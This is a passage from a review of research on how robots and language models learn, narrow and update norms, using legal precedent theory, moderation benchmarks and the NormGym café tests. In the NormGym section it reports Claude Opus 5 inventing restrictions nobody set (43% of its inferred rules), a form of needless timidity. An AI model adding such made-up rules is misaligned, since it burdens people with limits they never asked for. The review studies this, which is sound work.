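*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) takes this further with a system that checks whether somebody really doesn't care about a detail when their demonstration seems to show that they don't. The system names the detail in a question and asks for another demonstration that focuses on it. Some people found it harder to demonstrate with a particular detail in mind, so the researchers suggest first asking whether the detail matters at all.

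### Where does the prior come from?

The results can depend heavily on numbers that nobody can measure. If we move 0.1 of the prior from "not while I'm using them" to "touch nothing from now on", the probability of the first falls from 57% to 33% and the probability of the second rises from 43% to 66%. It would be hard to justify choosing one prior over the other.

One answer is to start with a preference for simple rules, as a model in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) does. The researchers drew a million random rules from a grammar and used the frequency of each as its prior, so short rules, which came up more often, got higher priors. The model also allowed for a stray label, with a probability of about 6% or 0.5% depending on the setting. But a robot can't work out from a rule's simplicity how often people change their minds. It has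 to learn that from experience, ideally with Ann herself.

New evidence also soon outweighs a poor prior. Suppose Ann lets the robot move her idle stapler the next day. She would do so with probability 0.05 under the first and third norms and 0.95 under the second. The probability of the second norm then rises to 96% with the original prior and 90% with the altered one. The robot's decision may also depend less on the prior than these probabilities do. With the costs above, the robot would not have touched the mug under either prior before Ann answered or gave a new verdict.

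Neither answer helps if the true norm isn't on the list. If the robot never considers that Ann may have changed her mind, it effectively gives that possibility a prior of zero, and no evidence can raise that probability.

### Too many norms to check

Listing every possible norm is rarely feasible. With three yes-or-no properties, there are eight kinds of object and 2⁸, or 256, ways to choose which kinds to forbid. With ten, the number of ways has 309 digits. Combinations of norms are also too numerous to list, because an exact calculation has to consider every possible set of norms. Oldenburg and Tan avoided this in their simulated orchard by having the learner update each norm separately.

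Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model suggest a few possible intentions and score how well each fits the conversation. They avoid using the probabilities that language models assign to sentences, because typos and text length can affect these. Their assistant also looks only one question ahead. These shortcuts make the calculation practical, and a language model is likely to suggest "while I'm using it" without anyone programming that condition. But the robot again depends on the right possibility being among the suggestions.

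### Misjudging how people speak

The same words can support opposite conclusions depending on how Ann usually talks. In the example, she had a 0.3 chance of saying "Don't touch my stuff!" if she meant only things in use. The probability of that norm falls from 57% to 18% if she is a precise speaker and the chance is 0.05, and rises to 80% if she habitually leaves such conditions out and the chance is 0.9.

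Feedback is just as easy to misread. In one of Hsiung and colleagues' simulations, the teacher scored the long-term consequences of the robot's current behaviour, but the robot treated each score as a rating of its last step. Robots that planned far ahead reached the goal but often crossed forbidden squares, while short-sighted ones avoided those squares but hardly ever reached the goal. Ho, Cushman and colleagues suggest in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that the mismatch is more general, because people use praise and punishment to tell a learner something. An algorithm that treats them only as rewards to maximise may therefore miss what the teacher meant.

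Adding more kinds of feedback doesn't automatically solve this. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* that different kinds can inform each other but can also have their own biases.

Researchers can at least test a model of how people speak. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models how a speaker chooses between telling a listener what to do (instructions) and telling it what is valuable (descriptions). In an experiment with people, the model predicted what speakers would say, and a listener based on the model worked out what they wanted. But the robot also needs to know how Ann differs from the average speaker. It could start with a model of the average speaker and adjust it when her answers to its questions show what she meant.

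### An instruction is also an order

Sumers and colleagues hope to encourage a shift from agents that obey language to agents that learn from it. One might object that when Ann says, "Don't touch my stuff!" she does more than give the robot information. Because the things are hers, she can create a norm that didn't exist before. If Blake says, "Ann doesn't want you touching her stuff," that may be equally good evidence of what she wants, but Blake can be wrong, and he has no authority to impose the ban.

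The Bayesian calculation can partly account for this. A hypothesis can include the idea that Ann's words changed the norm. Her third norm, for example, starts today because she announced it today. The robot is then uncertain about what she ordered, but she can remove most of that uncertainty by being explicit. Suppose she says, "Don't touch my stuff, even when I'm not using it!", and the probability of her saying this is 0.001 under "not while I'm using them" and 0.1 under the other two norms. The probability that she minds only while using her things then falls to about 4%.

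The remaining objection concerns this 4%. A robot that only compares expected losses would disobey Ann's explicit order if moving her things seemed useful enough, partly because she might not have meant it. That seems wrong. The small chance that she meant something else isn't a good reason to disobey her, though there may be good reasons, such as her scarf being on fire.

A better approach is to use the probabilities to work out what Ann ordered, without treating the small remaining doubt about a clear order as permission to ignore it. When her meaning is unclear, as it is at 57% to 43%, asking her also respects her authority, because she can decide even if she hadn't thought about idle things when she first spoke.

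## How can a rule be changed without discarding past decisions?

Common-law courts, such as England's, have faced this problem for centuries. Their judges have to respect earlier decisions, but the rules announced in those decisions are often too broad because earlier judges couldn't foresee every situation. A later court can narrow such a rule for a case that differs in some important way, which lawyers call distinguishing the earlier case. A court with enough authority can also reject the earlier decision outright, or overrule it.

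### Two tests for narrowing a rule

In *The Authority of Law* (1979), the philosopher Joseph Raz set out two requirements for distinguishing a precedent. The later court may change the earlier rule only by adding a condition to it, and the narrowed rule must still justify the decision in the earlier case.

Suppose someone once stopped a robot from moving a dusty box because it was somebody's property. The rule was "Don't move owned things." The robot now finds another owned, dusty box, but the owner of this one moved out a year ago and abandoned it. Here are three ways to change the rule:

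| Proposed rule | Does it only add a condition? | Does it still protect the earlier box? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't move owned things unless they are abandoned | Yes | Yes |
| Don't move owned things unless they are dusty | Yes | No, because that box was dusty |
| Don't move things that are owned or fragile | No, it widens the rule | Yes |

Only the exception for abandoned things passes both tests.

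Tan and colleagues' 2019 system also makes exceptions to its rules, but its threshold can allow an exception that permits a few forbidden objects, possibly including the one the rule came from. Raz's second test would rule that out. The system departs even further from Raz when it narrows a stated prohibition, because the narrowed rule doesn't have to cover any past case in which something was forbidden.

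Raz's tests still leave a lot of freedom. No two cases are exactly alike, so a court could nearly always find some difference and turn it into a condition. "Unless the box is green" would pass both tests if the earlier box was brown. But a court has to defend its choice in a written judgment, which other courts can read and reject, whereas the robot's search only has to find a condition with a good score.

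### Recording the reason as well as the verdict

The philosopher John Horty developed a formal theory of how past decisions limit later ones. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes its two versions, the reason model and the result model. Both represent a case by its factors, which are relevant facts that each favour one side.

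In the reason model, a past case also records which factors the judge considered sufficient for the decision. If the judge relied on a set of factors X, and D is the set of all factors on the other side, the decision establishes that X outweighs D. X with further factors on its own side therefore also outweighs D, or any part of D.

A collection of cases is inconsistent if it implies that one set of factors outweighs another and also implies the reverse. A new decision respects the precedents if adding it keeps the collection consistent.

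For the boxes, let's say that ownership counts against moving an object, while dust and abandonment count in favour. The first decision, made because the box was owned, establishes that "owned" outweighs "dusty". Someone could give three different reasons for letting the robot move the second box:

| Reason for allowing it | What the decision would establish | Consistent with the first decision? |
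|---|---|---|
| It is abandoned | "Abandoned" outweighs "owned" | Yes |
| It is dusty | "Dusty" outweighs "owned" | No |
| It is dusty and abandoned | The two together outweigh "owned" | Yes |

Someone could also forbid moving the second box because it is owned. That would mean ownership outweighs dust and abandonment together, which is consistent with the first decision. The precedent therefore limits the reasons people can give but doesn't settle the outcome.

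The chosen reason also affects later cases. Suppose the robot then finds a clean, abandoned box that somebody owns. If the second decision relied on abandonment alone, the robot may move this box too. If it relied on dust and abandonment together, whether the robot may move this box is still undecided.

The result model doesn't record which factors the judge relied on, so it treats all the factors on the winning side as the reason. This makes precedents weaker. Suppose the first box had also been fragile, which is another reason to leave it alone. Under the result model, we learn only that "owned and fragile" outweighs "dusty", which doesn't settle what to do with a sturdy, dusty box that somebody owns. Under the reason model, the robot must leave the sturdy box alone too, because the speaker's stated reason was "because somebody owns it".

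The 2019 system's cases contain even less information than the result model needs. They record only a verdict on an object, and the system has no information about whether each property counts for or against that verdict. Red, for example, might be a reason to throw something away or to keep it. People often give the missing information without being asked. The system turned "that's mine!" into a rule and an ownership claim, but it didn't record the reason with the verdict. Storing that reason would help it decide later which differences between objects justify an exception.

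Recorded reasons still leave room for different decisions, because a factor that was absent from the earlier case can always justify one, as abandonment did here. The more factors a designer gives the robot, the more ways there are to justify departing from a precedent.

### Building norms one decision at a time

In 2022, Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed that machines could acquire norms the way common-law courts develop them. In *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) describes an approach in which different people can add to a body of norms bit by bit, in response to particular circumstances. One possible application is a robot childminder.

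Suppose a father tells the robot that Mia can't play outside because she has a cold, even though she has finished her homework. His decision establishes that the cold outweighs the finished homework. A week later, Mia has another cold and has finished her homework again, but a friend has come to visit. Her grandmother may let her out because of the friend, but letting her out because of the homework would contradict the father's decision. Neither adult has to write a complete set of rules or anticipate the other's situation.

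Olson and Forbus's system would treat the two adults' statements as evidence and add up the support for each side, whereas the precedent approach keeps the father's decision and checks whether the grandmother's is consistent with it.

The proposal is theoretical. Canavotto's summary lists a formal account, the childminder application, open questions and work in progress, but no experiment. We don't know whether parents would give reasons that a robot could use, or how many decisions the robot would need to be useful. Horty later became a leader of a research project that combines language models, logic and legal reasoning to acquire norms for AI systems, according to WWTF's *Information and Communication Technology Call 2023*.

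A related approach has some test results. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, give each reason a numerical weight. In the simplest version, an action is required if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it, forbidden if they weigh less, and optional if the two balance. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones, searches for weights that reproduce the verdicts in past cases. A shorter 2024 summary with the same title reports an accuracy of at least 95% under "reasonable circumstances", and at least 80% when the training data cover only a small share of the possible cases.

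This method doesn't need anyone to record the reason for each verdict, and it can learn from verdicts that contradict each other. But no single past decision is binding, because the weights that best fit the whole collection may get some of them wrong. The weights also determine answers to questions that nobody has decided. If "owned" has a weight of 3 and "dusty" and "abandoned" have 2 each, dust and abandonment together outweigh ownership by 4 to 3. In the reason model, a person would still have to decide whether they do.

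Alcaraz and colleagues also allow for undercutters, which are facts that cancel a reason instead of outweighing it. Abandonment may be one, since an owner who has left a box behind for good arguably no longer has a claim to it. The difference matters if the abandoned box is also fragile. If abandonment only cancels the owner's claim, the robot still has fragility as a reason to leave the box alone. If abandonment is a strong reason to move the box, it might outweigh the fragility too.

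### Who may override a past decision?

A legislature can override precedents by passing a statute, which courts must then follow. So one might object that a person who states a new rule shouldn't have to make it fit past cases at all. Ann has authority over her own things, so she is more like a legislature than a later court. The robot has no more right to narrow her rule than a court has to rewrite a statute because it conflicts with the court's past decisions.

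The objection seems right as far as Ann's authority extends. She can withdraw any earlier permission to move her things, including one that Blake gave on her behalf. She can't withdraw permission to move Blake's things, and a guest can't withdraw it for either of them. On an online platform, the team that sets the moderation policy has the equivalent authority, within the limits of the law. Like a court, a machine that learns from cases may work out what existing decisions imply, but it shouldn't use them to resist a change by someone entitled to make one.

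A general statement need not cancel every earlier permission. English courts traditionally presume that a statute leaves the existing common law in place unless the statute's wording clearly changes that law. A robot could interpret Ann's instructions the same way. "Don't touch my stuff!" might leave her earlier exceptions in place, but adding "even when I'm not using it" should end them. No wording has that effect in the 2019 system, which is why Ann had so much trouble withdrawing her permission.

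New statutes usually apply only to later conduct. If Ann let the robot move her mug in the spring and withdrew the permission in the summer, the robot did nothing wrong by moving it in the spring. It should keep the old verdict as a record of what she allowed then, but stop using it to guide later decisions.

### When past decisions contradict each other

Horty's models assume that the past cases are consistent to begin with, but real courts contradict each other. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, illustrate the problem with disputes over trade secrets. In one case, a plaintiff who had taken security measures won, although the product could be reverse-engineered and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders. In another, a plaintiff with a stronger claim lost, despite having taken security measures, not disclosed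 the secret, and been deceived.

A third case has all of these facts. It is at least as strong for the plaintiff as the case the plaintiff won, and at least as strong for the defendant as the case the defendant won, so the facts alone support a decision for either side.

Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts using the dates of the decisions and the ranks of the courts, and they set out the details for courts modelled on those of England and Wales. Suppose the High Court has to decide the third case, and the plaintiff's win came before the defendant's. The result depends on which courts made those decisions:

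| Court that decided for the plaintiff | Court that later decided for the defendant | Result in the High Court |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Appeal | Supreme Court | Defendant wins |
| Supreme Court | Supreme Court, overruling itself | Defendant wins |
| Supreme Court | Court of Appeal | Plaintiff wins |
| A County Court | Another County Court | Neither decision is binding |

A later Supreme Court decision overrules an earlier conflicting one, which then stops binding other courts. The Court of Appeal can't overrule the Supreme Court. If it overlooks a binding precedent and decides against it, lawyers call the decision *per incuriam*, and it doesn't bind later courts. Later courts may therefore have to follow an older decision from a higher court instead of a newer one from a lower court.

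A robot needs to record who gave each verdict as well as when. If Ann allowed the robot to move her mug in March and a guest stopped it in May, a system that went only by date would wrongly follow the guest, even though Ann has more authority over the mug. Unlike rank among courts, rank in a household also depends on the object. Ann ranks above Blake for her mug but below him for his.

The Supreme Court needs a way to show that it means to overrule itself. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) explains that it usually sits in a larger panel when it does this. People could signal a change of rule to a robot with an agreed phrase, such as "from now on". Without one, the robot can't easily tell whether someone has changed their mind or made a mistake.

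In both papers, decisions made on the same day or in the same week can also count as simultaneous, so that neither binds the other. A court can't follow a judgment it hasn't had a chance to read. Similarly, suppose Ann and Blake give a robot conflicting instructions an hour apart in different rooms. If Blake hasn't heard what Ann said, the robot shouldn't treat his later instruction as a decision to overrule hers.

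This work provides definitions and logical foundations that Di Florio and colleagues hope others will use to check the predictions of legal AI systems. It doesn't include a working system or a test on real judgments.

### Giving newer norms larger penalties

A learner can also keep an old norm but let a newer one override it. In *Symplex*, Deane and Ray (2025) tried this with a simulated car that learned traffic norms from expert drivers' routes.

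The system looks for an action that is best under its current driving policy but never appears in the experts' routes. It treats this action as forbidden and uses a rule-learning program to generalise it into a rule such as "Stay on the road" or "Don't enter a junction on a red light." It then subtracts a penalty from the car's reward whenever the car breaks a rule, and repeats the process. Newer rules get larger penalties.

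After the car had learned to stay on the road, Deane and Ray gave it a larger map with a pothole in the way. Under an absolute rule against leaving the road, the car couldn't get around the pothole. In Symplex, the old rule penalized leaving the road but didn't forbid it. The system learned a new rule against driving into the pothole, and the car went around it and returned to the road. The old rule still applied everywhere, so leaving the road was still penalized where there was no pothole to avoid.

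The order of learning matters. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose reaching the goal is worth 50 and going around the pothole means crossing two squares off the road.

| | Stay-on-road rule learned first | Pothole rule learned first |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each square off the road | 5 | 20 |
| Penalty for driving into the pothole | 20 | 5 |
| Value of going around | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
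| Value of driving into the pothole | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 5 = 45 |
| What the car does | Goes around | Drives into the pothole |

The car has learned the same two norms in both columns, but in one column it drives into the pothole because it learned about potholes too early. A newer norm isn't necessarily more important. A car that learned to stop at red lights years ago and to park neatly last week shouldn't run a red light to park neatly.

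Penalties also add up. With the numbers in the left-hand column, a detour of five squares would have a total penalty of 25, so the car would drive into the pothole after all. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad the pothole is, which we can't tell from the date of the norm.

Ranking the norms by importance avoids both problems. *An Argumentative Approach for Explaining Preemption in Soft-Constraint Based Norms* (Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which drivers normally shouldn't overtake. If the other car appears obstructed, a more important norm requires them to overtake. If the other car is also in a danger zone, the most important norm forbids it again. The answer changes as the driver learns more, but the ranking doesn't depend on which norm the driver learned last, and no number of minor norms can outweigh a more important one. The drawback is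 that somebody has to supply the ranking.

Symplex is a three-page case study in which Deane and Ray describe a single traffic simulation and give no figures for how reliably the car made the right choice. The simulation shows that an old norm can remain in force while giving way to a new one, but it doesn't show that recency is a good measure of a norm's importance.

### Relabelling old cases when a policy changes

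Online platforms revise their policies often and have many more past decisions than a household robot. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a moderation system for the Chinese platform RedNotes that relabels old cases when the policy changes.

When someone publishes a post, one model extracts its topic, its main claim and the phrases most likely to break a rule. Another model turns this description into a list of numbers, so that similar posts get similar lists. The system finds the 16 most similar past cases, drops any that are not similar enough to the new post, and applies the most common label among the rest. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

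When the policy changes, moderators search for old cases that the revision might affect. They search by keyword and by similarity to a few example posts, then review the results and change the labels where necessary. Nobody has to retrain the models.

The researchers collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which experienced moderators sorted into four levels of risk. They used 40,000 of the posts as past cases and tested the system on 5,000 others. A revised policy then added exemptions, for example for posts that offer legal information or describe one person's experience without generalising to all men or women. This changed the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. The table shows recall, averaged over the four levels:

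| System | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw, with relabelled cases | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a trained classifier that also looks up examples | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Model trained on labelled posts | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Language model that looks up examples with their old labels | 64.9% | 53.8% |

CaseLaw lost only about one percentage point, which is impressive without retraining. But the comparison with the other systems is less informative than it looks. The revision changed a fifth of the labels, so if Class-RAG had kept applying the old policy, it would have scored about 63% (0.8 × 78.6), plus whatever it got right by luck among the changed posts. It scored 66.1%, so it had barely adapted. Lu and colleagues describe its collection of examples as editable, but they don't say whether they relabelled it. The results mostly show that current labels are better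 than outdated ones. We would need to compare CaseLaw with a retrained classifier to find out how much accuracy, if any, it loses by avoiding retraining.

The test also leaves out the hardest step, which is finding the past cases that a rule change affects. The researchers already had a revised label for every post, but moderators on a real platform would have to search for the affected ones. Lu and colleagues don't report how many this search would miss. A few scattered misses would do little harm, because other similar cases would outvote them. But if the search missed a whole group of similar posts, their old labels would outvote the rest whenever someone published a similar post.

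CaseLaw stores the moderators' reason for each label but uses it only for later review, not in the vote. The system is therefore closer to Horty's result model than to his reason model. It is looser than either because a majority of similar cases can outvote the closest one. The old cases don't limit what the policy team can decide either, since the team changes the policy first and the labels follow.

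### Keep, relabel, expire or down-weight?

Outdated norms are one of seven troubles that Steinert and Coggins identify with robots that comply with norms. A robot that learns from cases is especially prone to this, because nobody may tell it that an old verdict no longer applies. It can treat old cases in four ways:

| Treatment | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them unchanged | The norm hasn't changed | Old verdicts distort or block a new rule |
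| Relabel them | Someone with authority has clearly changed the norm | The system relabels too few cases, or too many |
| Let them expire | Old verdicts are rarely still valid | The system forgets norms that still hold |
| Give them less weight as they age | Norms change gradually and nobody announces it | Important old norms fade too |

Relabelling can change too many past cases as well as too few. Suppose Ann says, "Don't touch my stuff!" and the robot changes every past permission to touch her things into a prohibition. If she only meant the things she is using, the robot has destroyed its evidence that it may touch the rest. CaseLaw records every change of label, and a robot should do the same so that it can restore the old verdicts if it has misunderstood.

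Expiry removes good cases along with outdated ones. In CaseLaw's tests, cutting the collection from 40,000 cases to 20,000 lowered the average F1 from 83.8% to 78.4%, and cutting it to 5,000 lowered it to 72.3%. The policy stayed the same throughout, so these figures show only the effect of having fewer cases. A household robot starts with far fewer, and could lose its only verdict on an heirloom because nobody had gone near the heirloom for a year.

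Giving old cases less weight is gentler, but in the 2019 system it wouldn't be enough on its own. Suppose a case loses half its weight every six months, and Ann's permissions to move her mug and her scissors are a year old. Each then counts as 0.25, so her new prohibition has a conflict score of 0.5. The system would still narrow her rule, because it looks for the version with the lowest score and can bring 0.5 down to 0. To keep the rule as stated, it would first have to check whether that rule's score was already below the threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would then store exactly what she said.

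Age is also only a rough guide to whether a verdict is out of date. How often people change their minds about that kind of norm is a better one. If Ann has a 2% chance each month of changing her mind about who may move her mug, the chance that she hasn't done so in three years is 0.98³⁶, or about 48%. If the monthly chance is 0.1% for throwing away family photographs, the chance that she hasn't changed her mind in three years is about 96%. Using a single rate for both would either keep the verdict on the mug for too long or discount the one on the photographs too soon.

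If the robot allows whatever no rule forbids, forgetting a prohibition is also riskier than forgetting a permission, so permissions should expire sooner than prohibitions, especially where the robot could destroy something. When a verdict is about to expire, the robot can ask the person who gave it whether it still holds, and store the answer with the new date.

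## Do language models learn a norm better from a statement or from examples?

The 2019 robot could use only the conditions its designers had given it. A language model can use a rule or a list of past decisions written in plain English, and it already has a lot of information about human customs before anyone teaches it a particular norm. Whether it learns more from the rule or from the past decisions depends on the kind of norm.

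### Arbitrary norms

A fair test needs norms that the model can't already know. For NormGym, Li and colleagues made up 50 arbitrary norms for a simulated café and similar places. A language model controls a newcomer who walks among agents who mostly follow one of these norms. Any agent can break the norm, but doing so marks it with a red X that everyone can see for one step. One of the other agents doesn't know the norm, so there are always violations to learn from.

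The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. At each step it moves or waits, then writes down what it believes the norm is. It then uses its final belief to complete new tasks, such as ordering at the counter and leaving. The researchers designed every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it finishes the task without breaking the norm.

For comparison, they also told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm outright. These are its success rates in the café:

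| What the norm governs | Example | Norm inferred | Norm told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where agents may go (12 norms) | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 100% |
| How or when they may move (11) | Move only on even-numbered turns | 45.5% | 84.8% |
| How they queue (16) | Queue in a zigzag | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Who may use what (11) | Each group sits in its own area | 48.5% | 84.8% |
| All 50 | | 44.0% | 90.7% |

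GPT-5.6 Sol failed six times as often when it had to infer the norm from examples as when the norm was stated. The gap was widest for queues, probably because the model had to work out a whole path for a queue but only one fact for a rule about doors.

In places the newcomer hadn't seen before, the success rates were 40.7% and 88.7%. Both are only slightly lower than in the café, so the model's main difficulty is finding the norm in the first place. Claude Opus 5 did better at this, at 55.3% in the café, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, at 24.0%. None of the four smaller open models exceeded 3.3%.

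People reached 88.0%, but this figure overstates how well a typical person would do, because it counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so each norm had about four attempts. Li and colleagues wanted to check that people could solve the tasks.

### What the models overlooked

A red X marked every forbidden move in the café, so a move without one was allowed, and every move served as a labelled case. The models learned little from these cases unless they were the ones punished. Their beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw somebody else break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most people in the study said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own experience.

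In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents mustn't move within a distance of six of anyone in another group. It kept this belief from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without getting a red X. One of those moves was enough to refute the belief. Even if nine out of ten violations went unpunished, the chance of 173 unpunished violations in a row would have been about 1 in 80 million (0.9¹⁷³). The model revised the belief only when it got a red X itself.

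How the researchers presented the evidence may explain part of this. The newcomer's prompt stated in words when it had been sanctioned, whereas other agents' sanctions seem to have appeared only in the picture of the café. The newcomer's memory also held only the last ten steps and up to five older ones with sanctions, so older examples of compliance dropped out. But the 173 moves took place over 56 steps, about three per step, so its memory could have held around 30 of them at any time.

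The models also inferred norms that didn't exist. When Li and colleagues broke Claude Opus 5's final beliefs down into separate rules, 43% of the rules were unsupported additions. In one case, the model correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added an exit route and several areas to keep out of. Claude Opus 5 still had the highest success rate, because an invented restriction usually leads only to a detour. The success rate therefore wouldn't show that a newcomer was needlessly timid if it still completed the task.

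Irrelevant habits could mislead the models too, as they misled Wynn and colleagues' newcomer. For eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score, Li and colleagues gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model kept its perfect score on six. When the norm was a ban on leaving by the bottom door, it took the others' regular pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the ban.

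Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best training had the model both choose permissible moves and judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. It raised the success rate on the unseen norms from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes). In the exercises, the model's accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4% to 83.6%, but its beliefs in the café still barely changed when it watched others. The unseen norms also closely resembled the training norms, so a new kind of norm would probably be harder.

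The 90.7% is close to a best case for teaching by statement, because the stated norm was correct and included every condition, unlike "Don't touch my stuff!" No model received a statement together with cases that contradicted it. The comparison shows how much worse GPT-5.6 Sol does when it has to discover a norm, but not how much it would gain from the loose instructions people usually give.

### Written policies

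Online platforms put a lot of effort into stating their norms fully, but moderators still have to interpret them. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared two ways of teaching models to moderate Bluesky, a social network. The models got either Bluesky's policy, which runs to about 3,000 words with the detailed rules for applying it, or past decisions by Bluesky's moderation service. In the second case, they saw ten posts for each kind of violation and ten safe posts. The researchers labelled 4,000 posts by hand as a test, including 1,000 random ones, for which these are the results:

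| Model | Policy: precision / recall / F1 | Past decisions: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.67 / 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 / 0.67 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.92 / 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 / 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.88 / 0.42 |

The F1 scores are similar, but Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 were much more likely to flag a post when given past decisions. They caught more violations and wrongly flagged more harmless posts. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the platform considers missed violations or wrongly flagged posts worse. The small differences mean very little, because only about 27 of the random posts broke the policy, so a single post changes recall by nearly four percentage points. All six results are well above the 0.22 scored by Bluesky's own system.

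The comparison probably favours the policy slightly. The researchers labelled the test posts themselves, using Bluesky's categories, whereas the examples were decisions by Bluesky's service. In their sample of posts that the service had flagged, the researchers judged about one in six to be safe. A model that learned faithfully from the service's decisions would therefore be marked wrong on some posts.

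The choice of examples mattered a great deal. The results in the table are for examples that were typical posts of each kind. When the researchers instead chose the past posts most similar to the one under review, the models flagged far too many posts, often as rude. This was probably because Bluesky had flagged all the similar posts, while the safe examples came from organisations such as newspapers and universities. A model judging a crude joke would see crude jokes labelled as violations but none that Bluesky had left up.

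Gemma 4 also worked about 6.5 times faster with the full policy than with examples, which included images. The details in the policy were worth including, because spelling out each category's scope and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged.

### What precedents add to a policy

A moderator would normally have both the policy and the past decisions. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, measured what the decisions add. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but answer by choosing from a list of options. Each model had to decide whether a post broke a rule and, if so, which one. It first did this with only the written rules, and then with the five most similar past decisions as well. The list of possible answers stayed the same, so any difference comes from the added decisions. The table shows how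 often each model gave exactly the right answer:

| Test | Jev: rules | Jev: rules and precedents | Laya: rules | Laya: rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| A wider set of Reddit communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Jev improved every time, but Laya improved much less and got slightly worse in the large communities. Half of the Reddit comments broke no rule, so always answering "no rules broken" would have scored 50%. Laya never reached 50%, and Jev reached it on the wider set only with the precedents.

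The Facebook results suggest why precedents help. The policy has 41 categories, and a post may seem to fit several of them. A similar past post can show which one a moderator would choose when the policy's text doesn't. With only the rules, Jev recognised 98.2% of the violating posts as violations but chose the right category for only 27.6% of them. Adding precedents raised the latter figure to 54.3%. With precedents, Jev also flagged fewer harmless posts, although it still flagged about half.

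Precedents may also show how strictly a community applies its rules. The larger gain in the six big Reddit communities fits this, since a large community has more past decisions and is more likely to have one that closely matches a new case.

On the wider set, Jev identified the right rule for 43.9% of violations when it had both rules and precedents, but for only 26.5% with precedents alone. Its overall score was still higher with precedents alone, at 58.3%, mainly because it answered "no rules broken" far more often. With precedents alone, Jev could choose only among the rules that appeared in them, and this short list often left out the right one. For rules about reposts, the list included the right rule only 12% of the time. Jev also scored 72.5% with precedents alone in the six large communities, but choosing from a short list made the question easier, so this score does not show that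 the rules are unnecessary.

Mazzoni and Failla also tested Jev on Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky posts, with written captions in place of the images. Jev never received a written policy in this test. Adding the five most similar posts as examples raised its F1 from 73.2% to 79.1%, although similar posts had worsened performance in the original study. This time the similar posts could be safe or unsafe, so Jev could use them to tell the two apart. The models and the mix of posts also differed, so we can't be sure that this explains the reversal. But the result is what we would expect if a learner needs examples of permitted cases that are close to the forbidden ones.

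### Qualities that are hard to define

Examples ought to help most with standards that are hard to put into words, such as whether a joke has good timing, because people can often recognise such a quality without being able to define it. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, using criteria for judging jokes, stories, peer reviews and other texts. These criteria describe quality rather than forbid anything, but a norm such as "don't be tactless" calls for the same kind of judgement.

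Their measure, called recovery, works like a guessing game:

1. A model labels texts "yes" or "no" according to a message, such as a definition of good timing.
2. A second model sees 30 of the labelled texts, but not the message, and writes a rule that would explain the labels.
3. The first model labels new texts twice, once with the original message and once with the reconstructed rule.

(In the tests below, the same model played both parts.) If m stands for the labels from the original message and m′ for those from the reconstructed rule, recovery is the mutual information between them:

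I(m; m′) = Σ p(m, m′) × log₂ [p(m, m′) / (p(m) × p(m′))]

The sum is over the four combinations of "yes" and "no". Recovery is 0 if the two sets of labels are statistically independent. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit if half the original labels are "yes" and the rule reproduces every original label.

Across 236 criteria, average recovery was 0.046 bits with a definition alone and 0.048 bits with examples added. If the labels were evenly split and both kinds of error were equally common, these values would mean that the two sets of labels agreed about 62.6% and 62.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

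But 131 of the 236 criteria received no examples. Spangher and colleagues kept an example only if it brought a small model's labels closer to those that two larger models agreed on, and no example for these criteria passed. The two messages for each of these criteria were identical, so comparing them couldn't show any benefit from examples. The average gain for the other 105 criteria was still tiny, at roughly 0.004 bits. Three criteria, which concerned comic timing, surprise, and conflict in news stories, improved by more than the expected noise on both models used for the final measurement. Chance alone would produce fewer than one.

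A separate test added examples to each of 449 criteria, usually two "yes" and two "no". Recovery rose by 0.005 bits with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.007 with Llama-70B, and fell slightly with several other models. The examples helped partly by making the models' answers less one-sided. Given only a definition, Llama-70B had answered "no" to every text on 121 of the criteria.

Spangher and colleagues also let the second model pass along labelled examples instead of writing a rule. With Llama-70B, the rule worked slightly better than the examples. Recovery was 0.043 bits for a rule, 0.030 for four examples and 0.036 for all 30.

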